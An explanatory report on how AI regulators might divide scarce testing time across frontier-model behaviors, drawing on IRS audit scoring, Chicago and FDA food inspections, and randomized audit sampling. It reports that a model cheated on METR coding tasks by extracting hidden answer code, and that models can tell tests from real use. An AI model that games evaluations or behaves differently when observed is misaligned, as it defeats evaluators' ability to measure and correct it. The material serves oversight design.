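# How regulators can divide a limited testing budget across the behaviors of frontier AI models

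## Few tests, many behaviors, and a developer who adapts

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, the developers, train and release them. The same model may write software for one customer and answer medical questions for another, so it can go wrong in many ways, such as deceiving a user, helping someone prepare a cyberattack, or deleting files without permission. Several governments have set up bodies to test for such behavior before it does damage, under laws that differ a good deal from place to place.

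A regulator is the public body that decides which tests to run and can act on the results. It may run the tests itself or hand them to an outside body; whoever runs them is the auditor. The auditor has time to examine only some of the behaviors that matter, and the developer knows that testing is coming. Tax and food-safety authorities have worked on much the same problem for decades.

A behavioral test puts the model into a situation, records what it does, and scores the result against a standard. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model will read while working for someone else. Testers plant such instructions and count how often the model resists them. OpenAI reported 99.79% resistance, up from 96.23%, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. An automated attacker wrote the instructions, which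 is partly why such a test can run at large scale. A behavior family is a group of related behaviors that auditors test together, such as deceiving users or helping with cyberattacks.

### Why tests are scarce

A single query costs very little, and a computer can send thousands overnight, but tests that need people are expensive. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic ran automated tests of biological-weapons knowledge alongside two kinds of test that need human participants. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without. The model scored so high on the automated tests that those tests could no longer rule out the more serious of the two levels of danger Anthropic was checking for, so the company relied mainly on the red-teaming and the uplift trials.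 These took so long that Anthropic had to run them on an earlier snapshot of the model, and it used the automated scores to check that the snapshot was comparable.

Judging a model's output can be harder than producing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, and the score is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a score of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not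 consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and more queries would not have settled which scoring rule was right.

Auditors also need access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access, where the auditor can only query the model, from grey-box access to some of its internals and white-box access to all of them. Outside auditors often get only black-box access, which has proved unreliable for detecting hidden backdoors. A developer may also refuse access entirely. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described the first time that Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) out of pre-release testing. This was one company's decision about one model. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra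 only days earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Auditors also have limited time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of this kind, but Charnock and colleagues cite two Claude models for which outside auditors had one week. With three weeks or less, they argue, auditors can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests, build the software a particular test needs, or rerun failed tests. Longer windows can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model until the auditor's version no longer matches the public one. A similar problem can arise in short windows. With GPT-5.5, in April 2026, UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration of the model's safeguards, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the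 broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

### How much testing happens now

UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had one week. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for covert misbehavior, received one version on January 24 and another on January 26, for a launch on February 5. It judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. These figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from published statements using an AI model and spot-checked. It covers only cases with a disclosed duration, so typical practice could be better or worse.

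The compilation has no staff numbers for those three days. Under a later and more generous arrangement, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices in October 2026, with company equipment and access close to that of its own risk assessors (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more outside evaluators already at work, SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, though Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

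Closer access partly makes up for short testing windows. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model come too late for dangers that arise inside the company during development. But embedded evaluators still have to choose what to study. METR's first publication from its high-access work at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered only how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's broader work is also small in scale. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks among the evidence for its findings.

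### An illustrative regulator

Suppose a regulator has divided the behaviors it cares about into 40 families. Examining one family once, which we call a test slot, takes 50 hours of expert work, including designing the test and judging the results. Both numbers are invented, but they are not unreasonable given the cases above. One slot for every family would take 2,000 expert-hours. Six people working eight-hour days supply 144 hours in three working days, enough for two slots. They can fill four slots in a five-day week and 19 in the 20 business days of the European code, which covers less than half the families.

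| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | The budget: the number of test slots in one round |
| Z | The number of behavior families, 40 for this regulator |
| p | Selection probability: the chance that the regulator tests a given family in a given round |
| d | Detection power: the chance that a test finds a violation that is really there |
| V | What the developer gains by neglecting a family, in money, time or model performance |
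| K | The penalty the developer pays when a test finds a violation, in the same units as V |

If no family gets more than one slot in a round, the selection probabilities of all the families add up to G, so raising p for one family means lowering it for another. The average probability is G/Z. For a week's work by six people, that is 4/40, or one in ten.

### Three aims for one budget

A regulator may want its tests to find violations so that someone can fix them before release. It may also want them to deter violations by changing what the developer does before any test takes place. A third goal is to measure overall compliance, such as how many of the 40 families contain a violation or whether the next model is better than the last.

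Tests that look for failures are easy to confuse with tests that measure how common failures are, because both produce numbers. OpenAI built many of the tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card around conversations that its earlier models had handled badly. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average use.

Deterrence depends on the developer's own arithmetic. A developer that neglects a family, and so produces a violation, gains V for certain and loses K with probability p × d. If it cares only about that balance, it will do the work when

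p × d × K ≥ V.

A small example shows how the aims conflict. Suppose the regulator has one test slot and three families of behavior, with d = 0.8 and K = 10, and the developer knows the selection probabilities. In cybersecurity, the developer has done everything it knows how to do, and there is still a 60% chance that a violation remains, which no threat of testing will change. In the other two families, deception and flattery (telling users what they want to hear), careful training would prevent any violation. For each of these two, the regulator sees an even chance that the developer is tempted to skip the training, for a gain of V = 4. A tempted developer skips it, and a violation follows, unless p × 0.8 × 10 is at least 4, which means the family's selection probability p must be at least one half.

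| Use of the slot | Expected violations in the model | Expected violations found | Can the result support an estimate for all three families? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cybersecurity | 1.6 | 0.48 | No |
| Deception or flattery, by coin toss | 0.6 | 0 | No |
| Any of the three, with equal chance | 1.6 | 0.43 | Yes |

Testing cybersecurity every time finds the most violations. The coin toss reduces the expected number of violations in the model by one, but it finds none because the developer has already fixed the behaviors that might be tested. An agency whose funding depended on its findings would have a hard time defending that policy. Only the equal draw gives every family some chance of selection, which the regulator needs to estimate total violations. A slight tilt toward cybersecurity would make that estimate a little steadier. But the equal draw does not deter the developer, because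 each family's one-third chance of being tested is below the one-half chance needed for deterrence.

With three slots, the regulator could test everything and the three aims would not conflict. They conflict whenever G is well below Z, and there is no technical solution, because someone has to decide how much preventing a violation is worth compared with discovering one or improving an estimate. A mixed plan can partly serve all three aims.

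### One return, many lines

An AI regulator has to choose which behaviors to test, whereas a tax authority has to choose which taxpayers to audit. Tax authorities oversee millions of taxpayers, most of whom are not audited in a given year, and much of the science of tax inspection concerns how to select them. There are far fewer frontier AI developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the participants in a joint exercise on the risks of AI agents inside companies. With so few developers, a regulator that has access can examine every major model, and the developers can count on being examined.

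Testing a frontier model is more like checking some of the lines on one long tax return than choosing which of many taxpayers to audit. A tax authority can learn from thousands of past audits which kinds of return tend to be wrong, but an AI regulator sees only a few models a year, each different from the one before. One developer is also responsible for all of a model's behaviors, so if it hears of heavy testing for cyberattacks, it can move its safety staff to that family of behaviors and away from others. Unconnected taxpayers could not coordinate like this. And because a single training process produces all 40 behaviors, a fault in one may be a reason to suspect similar ones.

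The comparison is limited because a tax return already lists the items to check, and receipts can often show whether a figure is right. An AI regulator has to write its own list of families, and an unlisted dangerous behavior has zero probability of being selected. A family also has no single correct entry, since a model may behave well in the situations an auditor builds and badly in others. One slot covers only a sample of those situations, which is one reason to expect d to be less than 1.

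### Who adapts

The developer adapts before the test. It can focus its effort on the families it expects the regulator to choose, train the model on tasks resembling past tests, or, where the law allows, withhold access. It responds to both p and K, and a regulator can influence it through both.

The model may adapt during the test. UK AISI found that all the models in one of its studies could, when prompted, reliably tell its test scenarios from real use. A model that can do this might behave better in tests than in real use, which would lower d. The penalty K falls on the company, so raising it gives the model no reason to behave the same way in both settings.

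A developer that retrains a model each time a test catches bad behavior may remove the behavior, or may unintentionally teach the model to show it only where nobody is checking. METR raised this worry about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was fairly open, but wrote that it could become more concerned if future models displayed much less misconduct.

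## Ranking behaviors by risk score

A regulator with four test slots and 40 behavior families needs a way to rank them. Tax and food-safety authorities rank their targets by risk score, a number representing the expected value of testing each one. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has used these scores for decades, and official reviews describe in some detail how it uses them to select audits.

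### From score to audit

The IRS calls its best-known formula the discriminant function. In statistics, a discriminant function combines several measurements of a case into one number, using the weights that best separate two groups whose members are already known. For the IRS, the groups are, roughly, tax returns that contained errors and returns that did not. The IRS gets its examples from audits of randomly selected returns and updates the formula with new rounds of those audits.

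The score the IRS gives a tax return reflects the probability that something on it is wrong, according to *IRS Return Selection* (2015), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The score does not show which line is wrong. Any return that scores above a threshold becomes a candidate for audit. An IRS auditor may then read it, judge whether it is worth auditing, and mark the parts to examine. Returns that pass this review go to field offices, where a local manager assigns each one to an auditor, holds it, or drops it.

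| Stage | Returns, fiscal year 2013 | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 1,552,714 | |
| Read by a reviewer | 151,836 | 10% |
| Sent for assignment | 138,886 | 91% |
| Selected for audit | 77,446 | 56% |

The IRS's capacity shaped the final list of audits at least as much as human judgment about the score did. Only 5% of the flagged returns were audited, but reviewers rejected few of the returns they read. The biggest cut came before review, because the IRS reviews only as many returns as it expects to need, plus a margin. The next biggest came at the field offices, where some managers told GAO that they lacked an auditor of the right type and grade, or the money for travel.

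The IRS also divides the work so that no one person controls the whole process. The person who reviews a return cannot audit it, and managers recheck about 10% of the reviews. But a manager who drops a high-scoring return only has to stamp it, not record why. An agency that doesn't record reasons will find it hard to learn whether its staff corrected scoring errors or introduced new ones.

The IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed selected only about 22% of the field audits it closed in fiscal year 2014 directly because of high scores. About half were "related pickups", in which an auditor already examining one return opens the same taxpayer's return for another year or a related taxpayer's return. Many of these began with a high-scoring return, so scores led directly or indirectly to more than 22% of the audits. For an AI regulator, the nearest equivalent would be to examine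 a developer's earlier or smaller models after finding a problem in the newest one.

### A score that nobody updated

The IRS mainly uses a different system, the Dependent Database, for returns that claim refundable tax credits, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax. Of these credits, the Earned Income Tax Credit for low-income workers leads to the most audits. A set of rules compares each return with outside records, such as child support orders, and flags contradictions. A second model scores the flagged returns, and the IRS audits from the top of the list down until it has filled its workload, with no human reviewing the selection.

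GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found that some of the risk scores in this system differed by the taxpayer's sex and had not changed since 2001. The IRS said it had evaluated its rules regularly, but the validation it could document also dated from 2001. The second model's arithmetic was also flawed. It contained 44 rules that predicted an error, each with a confidence value, and it based the final score on the sum of those values and the number of rules triggered. As a result, a return could break every rule that another return broke, plus others, and still get a lower score. For example, if the score were an average, a return that broke one rule with confidence 0.9 would score 0.9, while a return that also broke a rule with confidence 0.5 would score only 0.7. IRS officials said they replaced this model in 2024, after 15 years of use.

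Old scores may also have contributed to unequal treatment. According to the tax blog Procedurally Taxing, researchers from Stanford University, the IRS and elsewhere estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from information such as names and locations. Disparities among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit accounted for an estimated 78% of the gap. IRS analysts have since confirmed that a disparity exists, though the agency calls the estimates preliminary. The analysts named outdated models and incomplete data on where children live as possible causes. Real differences in compliance could also contribute, for example if some groups more often use credits that are hard to claim correctly.

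The way the IRS counts its results makes this harder to resolve. Its main measure of success is the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax return as it was. A low rate is supposed to mean that the agency is auditing the right people. But if a taxpayer never answers the letters, the IRS usually withholds the refund and counts the audit as a change. Between 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the Dependent Database audits ended because the taxpayer did not respond. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Because the agency uses past results to plan future audits, GAO warned that it could be selecting people who do not answer their mail instead of people who broke the rules. IRS officials replied that past research had not found large numbers of eligible people among the nonrespondents, and they estimated that nonresponse inflates error rates to a similar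 degree for Black and other taxpayers.

An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by counting unfinished tests as evidence about a behavior. If a developer withdraws access halfway through, or the model declines to attempt the tasks, the regulator learns something about access or the test, but not much about the behavior. It should record these cases separately and exclude them from the data it uses to estimate probabilities.

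### Counting errors or measuring them

A score also depends on what the agency wants to find. Suppose a tax authority can audit one of two returns, with these invented figures:

| Return | Chance of an error | Size of the error | Audit time | Expected amount found | Expected amount per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $500 | 1 hour | $400 | $400 |
| B | 30% | $10,000 | 10 hours | $3,000 | $300 |

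An agency will choose A if it wants most of its audits to find something, and B if it wants the most money per audit. If it is short of auditors and has plenty of returns like A, it will also choose A, because ten short audits bring in more money than one long audit.

The Stanford team tested how much this choice matters by building models from the IRS's random audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit. A model that ranked returns by the predicted amount of unpaid tax found about twice as much as the IRS's existing method, and it selected Black taxpayers less often than others. Two other models selected Black taxpayers more often than others. One predicted only whether a return contained any underpayment, and the other predicted only wrongly claimed credits. The last model also found much less total unpaid tax than the existing method.

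The narrower objectives did worse on both counts in the simulation. Real audits have costs that the simulation mostly left out, and these may favor the narrower objectives. The IRS can check a credit cheaply by mail, but checking business income usually takes a trained auditor and a meeting. Black taxpayers file 21% of the non-business returns that claim the credit, but 11% of the business returns that do, so a preference for cheap audits would itself widen the gap.

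IRS officials have some evidence that the objective matters less than it did in the Stanford models. They told GAO that their planning software produces similar audit plans whether they set it to protect revenue or to finish audits quickly. But that software sets how many audits of each type one division will do each month, while the Stanford models chose individual returns, so both observations could easily be true.

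### Chicago's restaurants

Chicago has more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors. Around 15% of inspections find at least one critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. The city built a model to predict which establishments would have critical violations, so that inspectors could visit those first. It uses the predictions only to set the order of inspections, not to choose which establishments to inspect.

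The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a restaurant and converts the total into a probability. The developers fitted the weights to 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. The facts included past violations, the time since the last inspection, the day's high temperature, nearby burglaries, and which group of inspectors had made the last visit.

The result came from a simulation, though accounts of it often sound like a live trial. City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* explains that inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their normal order during September and October 2014. They found critical violations at 258 establishments, 141 of them (55%) in the first month. The analysts calculated each establishment's probability of a critical violation only afterwards, then reordered the same visits from riskiest to safest. The first half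 of the reordered visits would have included 178 of the 258 establishments (69%). Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* describes the same procedure and also calls it a simulation.

With the new order, inspectors would have found violations about seven and a half days earlier on average. The standard deviation was 25 days, however, and they would have reached some of the offending restaurants later than they actually did. The new order also could not increase the number of violations found, because it only rearranged inspections that had already happened.

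*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) examined the code and data that the city had published. The most influential input to the model was which inspector had last visited the restaurant. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups, and one group found critical violations in 41% of its visits while another found them in 2%. The model multiplied a restaurant's odds of a violation by about 4.7 if an inspector from the 41% group had made the last visit, but by only about 1.5 if that visit had found a critical violation. It put all 99 restaurants last visited by the 41% group among the first 234 visits.

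This helped predict citations, since 43 of those 99 restaurants received one. But the inspectors in that group may have been stricter, in which case the score would partly rank restaurants by who had visited them, or they may have covered riskier restaurants. The data cannot separate the two explanations, though studies elsewhere have found large differences between inspectors. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later found that the inspector effect also meant the model would find violations faster in some neighborhoods than in others. Changing how the city used the scores to schedule visits gave better results than retraining the model.

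Kannan and colleagues also questioned the simulation's assumption that a violation found in late October would have been there in early September. The assumption is doubtful for food-temperature violations, which are more common in summer. They concluded that the model's benefit after the city began using it in January 2015 was unclear. Inspections prompted by complaints found more violations than before, which should not have happened if inspectors were catching problems earlier. Routine inspections also found more. Stricter inspectors or a changing mix of restaurants could explain both increases.

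An AI regulator has one advantage over Chicago. If the developer keeps a version of the model unchanged, a fault present on Monday will still be there on Friday, which makes a simulated reordering of the tests much easier to trust. But the inspector problem applies just as much to AI testing. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Similarly, a family with a strict scoring rule could look far more dangerous than one with a lenient rule.

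### Federal food inspections

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees nearly 80% of the US food supply, uses a much simpler ranking. It sorts domestic food facilities into two categories, high-risk and everything else. The law requires it to consider the known dangers of the food, the facility's record, and how well the facility controls hazards. It must inspect high-risk facilities at least once every three years and the others at least once every five. GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, from January 2025, counted about 75,000 domestic facilities, about 17,000 of them high-risk.

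FDA has no such categories for the roughly 125,000 foreign facilities. It prioritizes those with a worse risk profile, based on the type of food and the facility's record, including whether the United States has refused its products at the border. FDA separately checks imports at the border. In fiscal year 2025, it reviewed nearly 75 million import lines (individual product entries in shipments) and collected more than 25,000 samples (FDA, 2026). Those figures cover drugs and other products as well as food. Even if every sample had come from an import, that would be about one sample for every 3,000 lines.

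The Department of Agriculture regulates meat, poultry, catfish and processed egg products. The law requires its inspectors to examine carcasses at slaughter, so it does not have to choose which slaughterhouses to visit the way FDA chooses among factories. This is more like stationing evaluators inside an AI company than sending them in for a week.

FDA's ranking has not made up for its lack of inspectors. *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025), by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), found that FDA had missed the three-year inspection deadline for 26% of high-risk facilities and the five-year deadline for 34% of the others. The pandemic explains part of this, but inspections had not recovered by 2023. In 91% of cases where FDA found a significant violation, it did not return within six months. HHS OIG still lists all four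 of its recommendations as unimplemented, with the next update due in January 2027.

The gap is wider abroad. FDA reads the law as requiring 19,200 foreign food inspections a year, but it averaged 917 a year from 2018 to 2023. Its own 2023 analysis found that 4,695 would be best, but FDA told GAO that it lacked the staff for that many too, and it does not use the figure in planning. GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) repeated in January that FDA had missed its targets at home and abroad. An outbreak of illness from cyclospora, an intestinal parasite, was later linked to lettuce from a Mexican farm. FDA had not inspected the farm for seven years, according to CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years*. Foreign inspections have fallen by nearly 35% since 2019, according to Perrone (2026), *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections*.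 The outbreak shows how long a facility can go uninspected when an agency has many more facilities to inspect than its budget covers, though it doesn't show that an inspection would have prevented the illnesses.

FDA also wastes visits. Nearly a third of the domestic inspections it counted toward its targets were attempts that the investigator could not complete, often because the facility was closed or out of business. The inspector general followed 8,732 facilities that had been only temporarily closed and found that 88% had no later inspection during the seven-year study. When a regulator records a family of behaviors as covered, it should also record whether a usable test took place.

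It is hard to tell from inspection findings alone whether an inspection program is working. The share of inspected food facilities with a significant violation fell from 1.8% in 2017 to 0.6% in 2023. Food may have become safer, inspectors may have become less thorough, or FDA may have been inspecting the wrong facilities. The inspector general asked FDA to determine which of these explains the drop.

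### A score for model behaviors

An AI regulator can build its score from four quantities. Let q be the probability that the model violates the standard for a behavior family, and H the harm that the violation would do if nobody fixed it. As before, d is the detection power. The cost of the test, c, is in hours of expert work. Then

score = q × H × d ÷ c.

The violation exists with probability q, and the test finds it with probability d if it exists, so q × d is the chance of a finding. Multiplying by H gives the harm the regulator can expect to uncover, and dividing by c gives the expected harm uncovered per hour. The formula assumes that someone fixes what the test finds. If a developer would ignore half the findings in some family, the regulator should halve that family's score.

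The regulator's tests take 50 hours on average, but some families cost more than others. Here are three, with invented numbers and harm in arbitrary units:

| Family | q | H | d | c (hours) | Chance of a finding | Expected harm found | Score per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.03 | 30 | 37.5 |
| Deceiving users | 0.40 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.20 | 10 | 20 |
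| Deleting files without permission | 0.60 | 10 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 27 |

A regulator that wanted a high success rate would test file deletion first and biological weapons last, just as a tax authority that wanted a low no-change rate would pick the audits most likely to change the tax owed. Ranking by expected harm puts biological weapons first and file deletion last. When the ranking also accounts for cost, biological weapons stay first, but file deletion moves ahead of deception because it is so cheap to test.

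With 100 hours, the regulator would use the whole budget testing biological weapons and file deletion. With 130 hours, following the ranking strictly would leave 30 unused, because the deception test needs 50. Testing deception instead of file deletion would use all 130 hours and raise the expected harm found from 35.4 to 40. So when tests are large compared with the budget, the regulator should compare combinations of tests instead of working down the list.

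The ranking also depends heavily on q for biological weapons, which is probably the number the regulator knows least about. File deletion ranks first if q is below about 3.6%, and biological weapons rank last if it is below about 2.7%. Few experts could say whether the right figure is 2% or 5%. The harm figure is just as uncertain and is also a value judgment, which a regulator should make openly. Chicago avoided that judgment by treating all 14 kinds of critical violation as equal.

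Including detection power in the score can steer testing away from behaviors that are hard to detect. Suppose a new model is better at recognizing tests, and d for deception falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The score for deception halves, so the regulator tests it less just when there is more reason to worry. Running the same weak test again would be a poor use of time, but the formula leaves out the option of building a better one. If 50 hours of design work would restore d to 0.5 for the next ten models, those hours may be worth more than any single test on the list. A regulator therefore needs a separate budget for test development, or the behaviors that are hardest to detect will stay at the bottom of the ranking indefinitely.

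### Where the probabilities could come from

Incidents are the most obvious source of evidence. If users report that a model has deleted their files, q for that family should go up. But users report only what they notice, and they may never find out that a model has deceived them. Chicago left complaint inspections out of its model for a similar reason. Research elsewhere had found that residents were more likely to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food.

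Reports can still be very good at pointing to particular problems. Chicago also tried FINDER, a system that used people's searches and locations to spot restaurants that might be making them ill. Kannan and colleagues report that 52.3% of the inspections it prompted found a critical violation, compared with 22.7% of routine inspections. But it led to inspections at only 132 establishments, while the city carried out 9,495 routine inspections over the same months, and it worked only after people had fallen ill. A regulator could use incidents similarly, to raise a family's score quickly, without treating a lack of incidents as evidence of safety.

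A developer's earlier models are another source, though more useful for some behaviors than for others. A fault that has survived several rounds of training will probably survive the next one, but developers work hardest on the faults they know about. The failure rate in OpenAI's prompt injection test fell about eighteenfold with GPT-6 Astra, so a score based on the old figure would have been badly out of date on the day of release. The IRS got into trouble with scores that were more than 20 years old, but a score for model behavior might be out of date within a few months.

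Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so the regulator will also want to use developers' own test results. The IRS can automatically check tax returns against figures from banks and employers, but an AI regulator has few independent records of a model's behavior. Developers also choose which tests to run and publish, and many of OpenAI's tests are designed to find failures rather than measure how common they are. A published weakness is still fairly strong evidence because a company has little reason to invent one, but the regulator should be more cautious about published strengths.

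The shortage of data is worse than any of these biases. Chicago had 17,075 inspections to learn from, and 14.1% of them had found a critical violation. If the inspections were independent, the margin of error on that figure would be about half a percentage point. Suppose a regulator has tested deception in five models and found a violation in one. Its best estimate is 20%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%, and even that assumes the five models were alike. With four slots per model and ten models a year, the regulator would add only 40 results a year, spread over 40 families.

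Expert judgment will have to fill most of the gap. Experts can give a range for q, and the regulator can check whether each family keeps its rank across that range. If many families change rank, a few broad tiers, like FDA's two, would reflect the uncertainty better than a list from 1 to 40. The regulator should record each estimate's source and date, and what would change it. Staff who depart from the ranking should write down why, which the IRS failed to require of its managers.

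The regulator can also check its scores the way Chicago did. It would take one older model that the developer has kept unchanged, have experts score all 40 families using only what they knew before its release, and then test every family once. This would take 2,000 hours, or a little over eight weeks for six people working full time. The regulator could then compare the amount of harm in the four highest-scoring families with the amount in four families drawn at random. One model would give only a rough answer, but a ranking that did no better than a random draw on the older model would not be worth using on the next release.

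## Keeping part of the budget random

A regulator that always tests its four highest-scoring families learns nothing about the other 36. Suppose its experts put the chance of a violation in some family at 2% when it is really 40%. The family then scores too low to be tested, so the regulator never discovers the error. The four results are also a poor guide to the model as a whole, because the regulator picked those families because it expected violations there.

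Tax authorities deal with both problems by auditing some people they do not suspect. These random audits may also deter cheating, since nobody can count on escaping one, but the IRS runs them mainly to measure compliance and improve its risk scores.

### The National Research Program

The IRS conducts random audits through its National Research Program. It uses a stratified random sample, dividing taxpayers into groups by income, type of business and use of certain tax credits, then drawing returns at random within each group. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes these audits as close to line-by-line, whereas an ordinary audit looks only at particular issues.

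The IRS samples some groups much more heavily than others and corrects for this with weights. The 14,357 research audits of 2014 returns represented 143 million returns, an average of about 10,000 each. Auditors raised the tax owed by an average of $5,024 per audited return. After weighting, the average was $1,218, because high-income taxpayers were heavily overrepresented in the sample.

The IRS uses the weighted results in its estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The gap was $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or 15% of the tax owed, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). The IRS also uses the same audits as examples for the discriminant function, its main risk score. Ordinary audits would be misleading for either purpose because most begin with a return that already looked suspicious.

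Random audits produce results slowly. The IRS published its 2014–2016 estimate in October 2022, six years after the last year it covered. With the same delay, an AI regulator would be reporting on models that are no longer in use.

The program has also shrunk. Between 2006 and 2014 it audited 12,756 to 15,635 returns a year. For 2019, the IRS drew 4,000 returns with a new AI-based method and another 4,000 with the traditional one, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. It drew about 1,500 for 2020 and 4,000 for 2021.

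The program was still running at the end of 2025, but it was under strain. According to GAO, the IRS finished a memo on its yearly sampling method in August 2025 but had paused work on a process for validating the AI models, citing competing priorities. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in early 2025 the research unit behind the tax gap estimate lost 63 employees who worked on AI.

### One set of audits for two jobs

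The IRS runs its research audits separately from the audits meant to bring in money. Henderson and colleagues, a team from the IRS and three universities, asked whether one set of audits could do both. They call this an optimize-and-estimate problem. It is a variant of the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player sees only the payouts of the machines they choose to play. Here each tax return is a machine, and its payout is the extra tax an audit would find. The player has to collect as much as possible and also estimate the average payout of all the machines, including those they never played.

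The team's method, adaptive bin sampling, audits the most suspicious returns outright and draws the rest at random, with better odds for riskier returns. With a budget of 600 audits, one year goes like this:

1. A statistical model, trained on earlier audits, predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The algorithm selects the returns with the highest predictions. In the two best-performing versions, these used up 80% of the budget, or 480 audits.
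3. It rescales the remaining predictions. One version turns a prediction r, on a scale from 0 to 1, into e^(a × r), where a is a setting. When a is near 0, all returns get nearly the same value. When a is 5, the highest possible value is about 148 times the lowest.
4. It sorts the returns into bins with similar values. Each bin gets a probability, π, in proportion to its average value, and a floor stops any bin's probability from getting too small.
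5. It draws a bin 120 times using these probabilities, each time picking one return at random from the bin.
6. When the audit results arrive, it estimates the average for the whole population and retrains the model.

Each return in a bin of n returns is therefore selected with probability p = 120 × π ÷ n. If the bin has 2,000 returns and π is 10%, p is 0.006.

Because the algorithm knows every p, it can correct for its own preference for risky returns. It divides each result by the selection probability of that return:

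estimated total = sum of (result ÷ p) over the audited returns.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, or inverse-probability weighting. A return with p = 0.006 turns up in about six draws out of a thousand and counts 167 times when it does, so on average it counts once. The returns selected outright have p = 1 and count once every time. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the IRS could repeat the draw many times. This works only if every return has some chance of selection, a condition we call coverage.

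### The experiment

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the research audits of 2006 to 2014. They already knew the result of every audit, so they could treat the audits as a complete population and check each estimate against the true value. Each year, an algorithm could choose 600 returns from a pool of about 11,300. It received the results a year late, so in 2008 it had only the 2006 results. For the first two years, every algorithm chose at random. The team ran the simulation 20 times, each time with a different random 80% of the data.

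They compared adaptive bin sampling with purely random selection and with greedy selection, which always takes the returns with the highest predictions. They also tried a mixture that chose 10% of audits at random and the rest greedily.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 | 36.5% |
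| Greedy with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5 | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 | 53.1% |

Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average. Spread is the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points. The no-change rate here is the share of audits that found less than $200. The two greedy methods estimated the average by running their prediction model over all the returns, while the other methods used weighted audit results.

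The second version of adaptive bin sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and its estimates were about 1.7 times as spread out. The 10% mixture could also have produced an unbiased estimate by using only its 60 random audits, but with a spread of 37.4.

The experiment left out things that matter to a real tax authority. It treated all audits as equally expensive, capped the largest 1% of adjustments, and ignored deterrence. The IRS was drawing on this line of research to improve how it selects audits, but it does not use any of these models to select real ones.

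### Greedy selection earned the most

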